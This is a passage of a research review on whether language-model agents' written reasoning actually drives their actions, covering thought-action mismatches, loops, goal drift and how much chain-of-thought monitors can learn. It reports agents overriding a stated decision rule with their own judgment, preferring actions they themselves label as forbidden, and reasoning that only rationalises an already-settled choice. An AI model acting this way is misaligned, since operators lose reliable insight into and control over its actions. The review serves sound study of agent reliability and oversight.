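In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language-model agents play Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator. In one condition, the agents reasoned step by step, wrote a line stating their decision, such as "call" or "raise", and then issued the command. When agents included the decision line, the command contradicted it 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

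Wang also had a program infer each decision from the agent's prose by searching for phrases like "should raise" and taking the last one. By that measure, Haiku's actions contradicted its prose 26.4% of the time, and Flash-Lite's did 22.0% of the time. Most of these apparent contradictions were errors in the program's reading, because the agents often mention several options before settling on one.

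This isn't a demanding test, however, because the decision line comes just before the command and the model has to do little more than repeat a word.

In real software work, the thought is usually less explicit, so someone has to judge whether the action fits it. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, did this by hand for 120 trajectories from three bug-fixing agents. The action did not match the thought in 1.4% of RepairAgent's steps, 3.2% of OpenHands' and 3.7% of AutoCodeRover's.

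Mismatches were more common in failed runs. Twelve of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained at least one, compared with one of its 10 successful runs. But its failed runs were longer, averaging 40 steps against 22. If every step had a 1.4% chance of a mismatch, 43% of 40-step runs and 27% of 22-step runs would contain at least one, so length could explain much of the difference. For OpenHands, the rate per step was higher in failed runs (3.5% against 1.0%).

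A single mismatch between thought and action can still waste many steps. In one run, RepairAgent found a plausible fix and planned to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. Its reasoning then became confused, and it continued to step 38 although it had a correct patch at step 6.

### From the reasoning to the decision

Wang found more trouble one link earlier. In a separate test, the agents had to write down their equity (their estimated chance of winning the hand), the pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the pot after paying it), the rule for choosing, and their decision. The rule was:

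$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{fold} & \text{if equity} < \text{pot odds} \\ \text{raise} & \text{if equity} > \text{pot odds} + 0.05 \\ \text{call} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one case, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167 and copied the rule correctly, but then called when the rule required a raise. Its stated reason was that its hand was only marginally strong against several opponents.

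About a third of Haiku's interpretable errors were of this kind. Another 38% came from poor estimates of equity, and the rest were close calls. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 8% of its errors and more often got the equity wrong.

Haiku was more cautious than the rule in 99.5% of its misapplications. Wang sees this as hedging, and an instruction to apply the rule mechanically did cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. However, the rule makes cautious errors more likely. If staying in costs nothing, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with almost any hand, so the only possible error is to be too cautious. The rule is also a crude way to play poker, and Haiku's call may have been the better move. But an agent that replaces a company's rule with its own judgment still isn't following the rule, even if its judgment is good.

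Stating the rule in the prompt without asking for written reasoning raised Haiku's agreement with the reference actions only slightly, from 53.1% with no rule to 54.6%. Agreement was 61.0% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but didn't state the rule.

### Exchanging the reasoning

These studies show how often reasoning, decisions and actions agree, but agreement alone can't show that the reasoning caused the action. Testing that requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the action changes too.

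*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. The researchers made two versions of each saved history, identical except that one file started out locked in the first and unlocked in the second. After the model wrote its reasoning for each version, the researchers swapped the reasoning between the two and recorded whether the next command moved the file.

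| File's real status | Reasoning in the prompt | Qwen3-8B moved it (of 114) | Qwen3.5-9B moved it (of 104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | None | 4 | 9 |
| Locked | Model's own | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Written for the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | None | 18 | 31 |
| Unlocked | Model's own | 45 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Written for the locked version | at most 2 | at most 2 |

The action followed the reasoning almost completely, even though the history still gave the file's real status. The swapped text usually included a conclusion about what to do, and the models seem to have followed that conclusion more than the facts behind it. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences about the lock, the action changed in just one pair.

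The results were less uniform when the agent had to work out whether the file was locked. In a second set of pairs, an announcement said that the file's lock had changed, without giving its new state. Qwen3-8B again followed the exchanged reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, up from 4 with its own reasoning. But Qwen3.5-9B mostly left the file alone with either reasoning, moving it in 12 of 303 pairs with the exchanged reasoning and 7 with its own.

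In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key and open a door in a small grid world. They combined the description of one situation with part of the reasoning from another. The model then assigned an average probability of 60 to 67% to the action that belonged to the borrowed reasoning, and 13 to 17% to the action it had originally chosen in the described situation.

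A single added sentence could change the model's choice. When the sentence claimed that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if its preference for its first choice was below 70%, and it still switched 62.5% of the time when that preference was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases.

### Correct judgments that don't reach the action

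If written reasoning has this much influence, we might expect a model that judges a situation correctly to act correctly too. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models and 1,076 tasks. In one setting, the model only had to name the tools a task required. In the other, it worked on the task freely, and the researchers recorded which tools it called.

The results for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one ordinary and one trained to reason, show how much depends on the type of task.

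| Task and version (% of tasks) | Judged and acted correctly | Judged correctly, acted wrongly | Judged wrongly, acted correctly | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside tools, ordinary | 53.23 | 43.87 | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Needs outside tools, reasoning | 92.16 | 4.31 | 2.35 | 1.18 |
| Needs no outside tools, ordinary | 6.28 | 1.76 | 38.94 | 53.02 |
| Needs no outside tools, reasoning | 4.77 | 19.85 | 13.57 | 61.81 |

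Li and colleagues measure the gap between knowing and acting by subtracting the third column of figures from the second. On tasks that needed outside tools, the gap was 42.58 points for the ordinary version and 1.96 for the reasoning version. This was a real improvement, since the share of tasks with the right tool calls rose from 54.5% to 94.5%.

On tasks that needed no outside tools, the reasoning version used tools appropriately only 18.3% of the time, down from 45.2%. Other reasoning models also called tools they had judged unnecessary; Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 42% of these tasks with reasoning on. So reasoning made models more likely to make necessary calls, but it didn't reliably prevent unnecessary ones.

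An unnecessary call isn't always a mistake. The customer-service policy in τ²-bench required a calculator call even for an easy sum, which could count as an error in this benchmark. This benchmark also elicited the judgment and the action separately, so a mismatch doesn't mean that the agent wrote one thing and immediately did another.

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure the gap within a single decision. They trained classifiers to read the model's belief about its position from its internal activity, giving a probability $\hat q(s)$ for each state $s$. They also estimated from its past choices how much it valued each state, $g(s)$. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, the belief-action gap is:

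$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

When the model doesn't choose the best action for what it believes, it loses value by its own estimated preferences. This loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it reasoned. But the estimated values predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among the four actions, so the 0.467 figure is especially unreliable. In three cases that are easier to interpret, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path but still walked into it.

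The same split can occur with judgments about whether an action is allowed. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave three open-weight models scenarios in which an action was possible but against policy. Sometimes a model labelled the action "BLOCK" and still preferred it to the permitted alternatives. The researchers altered the models' internal activity to push their judgment further towards "BLOCK". This changed their preference among actions by only 1.0 to 3.6% as much as a push aimed directly at the action.

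This seems to contradict the reasoning exchanges, but in a follow-up test Chen and colleagues kept the written label fixed, so the internal judgment couldn't affect the action by changing the text. When they let the label change in one model, Mistral, the preferred action shifted strongly if the label flipped and hardly at all if it didn't. In Mistral at least, the judgment apparently affected the action mainly through the text the model wrote.

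### From the evidence to the reasoning

A thought can also lead to the wrong action because it starts from the wrong facts. In the file experiments, Qwen3-8B was sometimes given a note from an earlier turn that listed a file as unlocked, followed by an announcement that the file's lock had just changed. It moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases without new reasoning, and still did so in 21 with new reasoning.

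In all 21 cases, the same file's lock had also changed earlier in the run, and the model may have confused the two announcements. When Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence and reran the test, the errors fell from 26 to 13.

Software agents also misread results. Bouzenia and Pradel found that about 3% of the thoughts in RepairAgent and OpenHands misinterpreted the preceding result, and another 3 to 7% made no use of it. In one run, RepairAgent wrote that all the tests had passed and, in the next step, that the bug was still there. RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5, so such plain contradictions are probably rarer now.

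In long investigations, the agent may never find the evidence. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose failures in cloud software. Their ReAct agent ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and received saved alerts, logs, measurements and configuration changes from an incident. It had to name the components that caused the failure and explain how it spread.

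The agents often failed to follow the links from a failing component to the one responsible, so the decisive evidence never entered their context. They seldom ignored evidence they had retrieved, but the order in which they found it mattered, and early wrong beliefs tended to persist. When the researchers rearranged investigations to run from the symptoms to the cause, without adding information, models reached the right answer consistently in 14 to 70% more cases.

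### Plans that agents abandon

The prompt for this agent set out an investigation in six phases and told it not to skip any:

1. List the available files and learn how the services depend on one another.
2. Read all the alerts and work out when the incident began and how long it lasted.
3. Form hypotheses and write a plan for testing each one.
4. Collect evidence for and against them.
5. Build a causal chain from the original fault to its effects.
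6. Check that the diagnosis explains every alert, then submit it.

The agents often did not follow the plans they wrote. o4-mini abandoned its plans in more than half of cases, and so did Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Jha and colleagues give three reasons. Some agents failed to update a plan when new evidence made its remaining steps irrelevant. Others lost track of earlier steps as the context grew. Some decided too soon that they had found the cause and skipped the remaining checks.

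Only some of these departures are mistakes. If the first test rules out a hypothesis, the agent has no reason to run the other tests for it. The written plan is then out of date, but the investigation may be fine. Jha and colleagues don't say how often each reason applied, so we can't tell how much of the abandonment did harm.

Stopping too soon is dangerous. In one example, a flash sale sends a surge of traffic through a chain of services until the database runs out of memory. The memory error looks like the cause, and an agent that stops there will lead engineers to restart the database. Its memory will then fill up again because nobody has dealt with the traffic.

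The high rate of abandonment is compatible with the near-perfect agreement in the poker study. An agent can carry out every decision it states for the next step and still drop a plan made 20 steps earlier, because each thought is a new decision and the old plan is only one part of a long context.

The researchers also classified the failures in their trajectories. Repeated steps were the largest category. Mismatches between reasoning and action accounted for 13.2% of failures, and disobeying explicit task instructions for 11.8%. The 13.2% isn't comparable with Bouzenia and Pradel's 1 to 4%, which is a share of all steps rather than of failures.

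Putting a better procedure in the agent's prompt did not solve the problem. Jha and colleagues designed a procedure in which the agent examines one component at a time, labels it as an origin or a symptom, and revisits the label after learning something about a neighbouring component. With this procedure in its prompt, GPT-5.1 ran 35 scenarios three times each and found 40.0% of the root causes in at least one run, but only 2.9% in a majority of runs. When a program managed the sequence and the model judged only one component at a time, these figures rose to 91.4% and 88.6%.

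Some of the results for the prompted version look odd. Gemini 3 Flash found 71.4% of causes in at least one of three runs but none in two or more. If each run had the same independent chance of success, it should have found about 27% of causes at least twice. A technical problem affecting whole runs may have contributed, so the comparison probably exaggerates how badly models follow a written procedure.

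### When reasoning weakens attention to instructions

Asking a model to reason can also make it fail to meet the prompt's requirements. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without an instruction to think step by step, using two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. ComplexBench combines requirements that depend on one another.

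| Requirements met (%) | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

Nearly every model did worse with reasoning, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss on IFEval was tiny. That model was the newest Claude tested and is now old, so we can't infer from these results how much current reasoning models lose. The tests also involved single replies without tools.

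Li and colleagues read the replies and found that reasoning helped with some requirements, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and broke a simple rule, or added something helpful that the prompt had forbidden. An agent that adds a friendly explanation to a message that must contain only a legal notice would make the same kind of mistake.

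To look for a cause, they measured how much attention the model paid to the requirements as it wrote its answer. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. If $C$ is the set of tokens that state the requirements, and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ is the weight that layer $l$ of the model gives to token $j$ at step $t$, their measure is:

$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

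This average was usually lower when the model had reasoned first. Some drop is expected, because the weights add up to 1 and the reasoning adds more text to spread them over. More tellingly, attention in a small Qwen model fell further when reasoning hurt than when it helped. But this is a correlation in one small model, and the length of the reasoning did not predict how well models followed instructions.

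Demonstrations did not reliably fix the problem. The researchers corrected typical failures by hand and added four of the corrected examples, with reasoning, to the IFEval prompt. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 79.5% to 87.4% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 77.3% to 44.5%.

### What a thought tells an operator

An operator reading an agent's log can usually see both the thought and the command. Because the two nearly always agree, the operator learns little from the stated decision that the command doesn't already show, but can learn much more from the reasons for it. In the HANDBOOK.md finance task, for example, anyone who knew the staff could have seen from Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning that it had confused the analyst with the controller.

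A thought may give reasons for a choice the model has already settled on. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and made it choose an action immediately. In the median case, its choice stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text contained an explicit commitment to an action, the model's choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. A person reading those tokens would think the agent was still deciding.

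The later text could still affect the choice, since inserting a sentence often changed even a strong preference. But the text sounding deliberative is poor evidence that the agent is undecided.

Models also work some things out without writing them down. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B, a small model, almost always reported correctly whether a file was locked when the prompt gave the current status. If the status had changed since the prompt stated it, the model tended to answer with the old one, and written reasoning made it much more accurate. A more capable model can presumably work out more without writing it down, so the absence of a worrying thought in its written reasoning is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

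Operators also need to check that they are recording the reasoning. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns it in a separate field, so someone who saved only the replies would miss nearly all of it. In the poker study, fewer than 1% of the model's replies contained a conclusion in prose that Wang's program could read.

A developer can test how much an agent's thoughts affect its actions by replacing some of the thoughts in saved runs and checking whether the next action changes. If it does, a monitor that reads the thoughts has access to something that affects behaviour. If it doesn't, the agent may be relying on the rest of its context or on unwritten reasoning. In either case, the agent may still take an action that its thoughts label as forbidden.

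## The agent's own history as a competing example

The steps that an agent has completed stay in its context. They have the same form as the steps in a demonstration, so in-context learning can work on them in the same way. Suppose a prompt contains two demonstrations of eight steps each, and every step takes about 100 tokens. After $t$ steps of its own, the agent has written this share of the worked steps in its context:

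$$\frac{100t}{1600 + 100t} = \frac{t}{16+t}$$

| Steps completed | Tokens of demonstrations | Tokens of the agent's own steps | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,600 | 500 | 24% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% |
| 30 | 1,600 | 3,000 | 65% |

The agent's own steps concern the current task and appear closer to its next output than the demonstrations do. If those steps are good, they should help it keep working well. But if it has skipped the same check three times, its context contains three examples of skipping it. Many current agents start without demonstrations, so their own steps are the only worked examples they have.

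### Why repetition feeds itself

In the original ReAct experiments, failed runs often repeated the same thoughts and actions. This may be partly because language models tend to repeat text already in their input, even when they aren't using tools. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated sentences up to 100 times in a language model's input and recorded the probability the model gave to each token. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further repetitions raised it more, until it levelled off.

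This happened even with strings of random words, but the effect was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, and each one then becomes more likely to recur. The model had only 750 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles, so these results don't show how strong the effect is in a current agent.

An agent's context also contains error messages, which ought to discourage it from repeating a failed call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether they do. Let $C$ be the context before a failed call $a$, let $o$ be the error message, and let $\pi$ be the probability that the model writes the whole call. The "corrective gain" is:

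$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

If $G$ is positive, recording the failure made the call less likely. To separate copying from understanding, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, $o_\varnothing$, that gave no hint of success or failure:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_\varnothing) - \log \pi(a \mid C)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, o) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_\varnothing)}_{\text{understanding}}$$

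A model that learns from the error message should have a negative second term large enough to outweigh the first.

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. The models worked in a simulated office with twelve tools, and three of them also repaired short Python programs. Gumaan created the failed calls by introducing a typical mistake, such as a missing argument, into correct calls.

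In the office setting, recording the failure made every model more likely to repeat the call, multiplying the probability of each token by about 2.8 on average. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message also made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the message reduced the probability of repeating the mistake, but far less than copying increased it.

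Greedy decoding reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. The rate varied widely between models. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the call in 27 to 43% of cases, one Qwen model did so in 3%, and the other Qwen model and Llama never did. Within each family, larger models copied less. Gumaan doesn't claim to know whether the effect persists in frontier models.

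### What helps a small model stop

Telling a model not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability that it would repeat one in the two models on which Gumaan tested this. More detailed error messages didn't help measurably either. Gumaan's explanation is that an instruction can't easily outweigh a string that the model can still copy from its context. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase across all six models. A note containing only "attempt 1 failed" worked about as well, so the benefit came mainly from removing the call's text.

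Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps.

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved (%) | Failed actions that repeat an earlier one (%) | Runs ending in a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept with the error message | 42 | 31 | 29 |
| Kept, with an instruction not to repeat | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Replaced by a description | 33 | 16 | 8 |
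| Deleted | 33 | 80 | 67 |
| Kept, with exact repeats blocked | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Replaced, with exact repeats blocked | 33 | 7 | 4 |

Deleting the failed step was the worst option because it restored the context that had produced the mistake, and greedy decoding then produced the same mistake again. The result may be less extreme at higher temperatures, where random sampling would add some variation.

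Blocking exact repeats prevents the model from completing any call that has already failed. This reduced repetition but didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one run, the agent had written the same faulty file-writing call five times. With blocking, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

The instruction not to repeat produced the highest success rate, equivalent to four more tasks than the standard treatment. It is unclear whether the instruction reduced repetition in these runs, because the 95% interval extends from a 44-point fall to a 12-point rise. The evidence that such instructions fail therefore comes mainly from the probability measurements.

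### Repeating completed work

Larger agents also repeat successful steps. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a call that has the same arguments and returns the same observation as an earlier one. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

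The main tests used Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of coding problems converted into tasks with tools. The agent looped in 29.0% of runs when it kept its full history. When a program replaced older steps with a summary whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, the figure rose to 57.3%.

Chen and colleagues removed the most recent completed call and its result from 300 saved histories. The agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the call and its result were present. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the action 15.3% of the time with the exact record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the action and its result, and 43.3% with no record.

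This seems to contradict Gumaan's finding that a record makes repetition more likely. But Gumaan's probability test used mistakes the models were unlikely to make on their own, so an error message could not make them much less likely. Chen and colleagues tested actions the model had chosen and might well choose again. When Gumaan's small model chose its own actions, deleting the record also caused far more repetition. The clearer difference is that removing the exact wording helped Gumaan's small models but not the 8-billion-parameter one.

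Keeping the record doesn't prevent loops. In about a quarter of the runs with summaries, Qwen3-8B repeated, word for word, a call that was still in its context. Another program blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, but the agent kept proposing them just as often.

Loops also occur in much stronger models. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. Some of this gap probably arises because difficult tasks cause both loops and failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate was 2.9 times as high with summaries as with the full history, but this comparison included only runs long enough to need a summary. Longer runs have more opportunities to loop, so summarising itself probably increases the rate by less.

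### Training on the moments where agents repeat themselves

Chen and colleagues used these loops as training data. They paired each looping action with the first later action in the same run that was different and didn't loop. In the server task, they paired the repeated search with the command that finally marked the server as visited. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. They didn't need anyone to label the right action or whether the run succeeded.

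| Model, with summaries | Runs with a loop, before → after (%) | Tasks solved, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3 → 6.1 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9 → 12.3 | 45.1 → 52.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5 → 12.9 | 37.7 → 44.8 |

The contrast with the bad action mattered, because Qwen3-8B still looped in 37.7% of runs when it only learned to imitate the later action. The preference training also reduced repetition from 43.3% to 15.0% when the record was missing.

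At 250 saved loop points, the trained 8-billion-parameter model ended the run 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6% before training. It chose the particular action that had ended the loop 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than before. It solved about as many tasks as before in about a third as many steps per task, so much of what it learned may have been when to stop.

### Useful retries and loops

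Repeating an action can be right, such as when a search fails because of a brief network fault or an agent needs to check whether a long job has finished. Chen and colleagues don't count a repeat as a loop if it returns something new. After training, 69.8% of the model's remaining repeated actions returned new information, up from 29.9%.

Their rule would still misclassify some cases. It would count an agent as looping if the agent checked a job and saw "pending" twice, even if waiting was the only sensible option, and it would miss a loop in which the agent changed an irrelevant argument each time. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) uses a broader test, in which a language model looks for equivalent actions that follow negative feedback and make no progress. This can catch reworded repeats, but the result depends on how the model assesses progress.

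Simpler rules can still help filter training data. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) removes any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. Open models often got stuck reading files in small chunks, and training on such runs reinforced the habit even when the runs had passed all their tests. Bouzenia and Pradel also found that repeated actions were strongly associated with failure in software agents. Switching to a different action was often a good sign, for instance when an agent moved from locating a bug to proposing a fix.

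### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's earlier mistakes can make further mistakes more likely even if it never repeats an action. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

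Most models got the first step right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models told to answer without reasoning, completed 15 turns without an error in less than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share of error-free runs would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which is what this report calls drift.

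The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones to separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of its content. Even with a perfect history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained nearly perfect. But even these large models made more errors as the number of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it has the same source as in-context learning, since in both cases the model continues the pattern in its context.

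Qwen3 models with thinking enabled didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reinforcement learning may have taught them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. The program also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, which may have made each answer less dependent on the earlier ones.

The type of task also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model that only had to add one to a written counter at each step kept count in conditions where the running sum fails. On more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues estimated that similar patterns occurred in 48% of ALFWorld failures, 33% of WebShop failures and 20% of failures on GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark. These rough estimates are based on written descriptions of the failures and include agents that misjudged their progress or kept trying similar plans.

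### Drift from the instructions

A long history might also weaken the effect of the original instructions, because each new turn takes some of the model's attention away from them. Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed this account, known as attention decay, in 2024 to explain why chatbots lose track of their instructions.

If length alone were responsible, any sufficiently long history should cause drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, compared histories with different content. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to favour environmental stocks. The drift score at step $t$ was:

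$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

$B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the instructions, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that don't, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. A fund with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones has a score of 0.3.

GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, but the newer models hardly did. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. Thinking models resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. All of these models are about a year old or more, so current models may recover better.

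The score may exaggerate how much the models copied, because it measures everything the fund owns, including investments a model inherited when it took over. In a related test where the goal changed partway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget. With a less explicit version of that requirement, GPT-5-mini also failed to recover fully from the inherited history.

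A further experiment tested more directly whether models follow their own history or their instructions. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers edited its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with thinking usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The new instruction was in the same position for every model, so its distance from the next action can't by itself explain why the models responded differently.

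The results also depend on the task. When the agents had to order patients in a simulated emergency room, most newer models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choice of actions may explain this, though the runs also differed in length.

### Drift that settles

Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared the word choices of smaller models with those of GPT-4.1. They measured drift as the divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

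$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here $q_t$ gives the tested model's probabilities at turn $t$ and $p_t$ gives GPT-4.1's. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules on tone and length, while new requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In another task, models played customers with a fixed goal. In both tasks, divergence fluctuated around a stable level.

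Dongre and colleagues suggest that a restoring force pulls the models back. They fit the change in divergence from one turn to the next as $\Delta D_t = a + bD_t$, so a negative $b$ means that high values tend to fall. But $b$ would also be about −1 if $D_t$ varied at random around a constant level, and for the two Llama models without reminders $b$ was −1.05 and −1.43. So the results are reasonable evidence that divergence didn't build up, but weak evidence for a restoring force.

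They also don't show that a tool-using agent will keep to its procedure. The tested models played the customers, not the agents with tools, and eight turns is short compared with many agent runs. Behavior can also remain stable at a bad level.

### Trimming, summarising and restating

Removing old turns can help when they contain errors and the agent no longer needs them. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, Gemma3 12B lasted longer when its context held only the most recent turns. It needed only the latest total from its history. Investigations and software tasks usually depend on older results, so removing them can make the agent redo work.

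Chen and colleagues compared several ways of shortening the history for Qwen3-8B. One agent kept its full history, and the others shortened theirs once it passed 4,096 tokens, a very low limit for a current model.

| History available to the agent | Runs with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0 | 31.7 | 24,319 |
| Summary of older steps | 57.3 | 25.1 | 23,915 |
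| Summary with a list of actions tried | 62.7 | 23.3 | 24,509 |
| Older steps available by retrieval | 42.7 | 27.7 | 26,127 |
| ACON, a compression method | 46.3 | 29.3 | 20,542 |
| Older steps cut off | 65.3 | 18.0 | 34,794 |

Ordinary summaries saved less than 2% of the tokens because the agent took more steps. Cutting off older steps increased total token use by 43%. Each method ran on 300 tasks, so differences of a few percentage points in success rate could be due to chance, but cutting off the history was clearly harmful. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also looped more with each of five shortening methods. Its loop rate was 34.0% with the full history and between 47.1% and 64.4% in runs where the program shortened the history.

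Restating the goal puts another copy of the instruction near the next output but leaves the history in place. When Dongre and colleagues reminded their simulated customers of the goal at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6 to 12%, and a language model's rating of how well the replies matched the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. But in the rewriting task, with reminders, the estimated stable level of divergence fell for the smaller Llama model and rose slightly for the 70-billion-parameter one.

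Asking a model to check its history is more demanding than reminding it of the goal. Sinha and colleagues had models verify their previous total before each new addition. Gemma models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell sharply. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

An agent can also write its own reminders. In *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026), a model divided each task into four subgoals before it started, then named the current subgoal and assessed its progress before each action. In ReflAct, an earlier method, the agent considers only the final goal at each step. With Llama 3.1 8B, success on ALFWorld rose from 35.8% under ReflAct to 50.7% under SGG-ReflAct, and the share of invalid actions fell from 43.3% to 29.9%. The benefit depended on whether the plan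 named the operations that the task required, and plans that omitted them could make the agent do worse.

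## Variation between runs on the same input

When two runs of an agent on the same prompt differ by a single token, they can go on to take different actions. The initial difference may come from random sampling, tiny variations in the computer's arithmetic, or tools that return different results.

### Random sampling

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a small example of how sampling affects an agent. A customer-service agent must choose its next action, and the model scores looking up the order at 2.5, escalating the case at 1.35, asking a question at 1.0 and denying the request at −1.0. The temperature formula turns these scores into probabilities. The sum of their squares is the chance that two independent runs choose the same action.

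| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 26% | 21% | 8% | 32% |

A different token in a command can change which tool runs or which records a database returns, whereas in ordinary conversation it often changes only the wording.

Computers generate these random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. With the same seed, model, context and arithmetic, a sampled run repeats exactly. But a developer who uses a model through a company's servers usually can't control the arithmetic.

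### Different output at temperature 0

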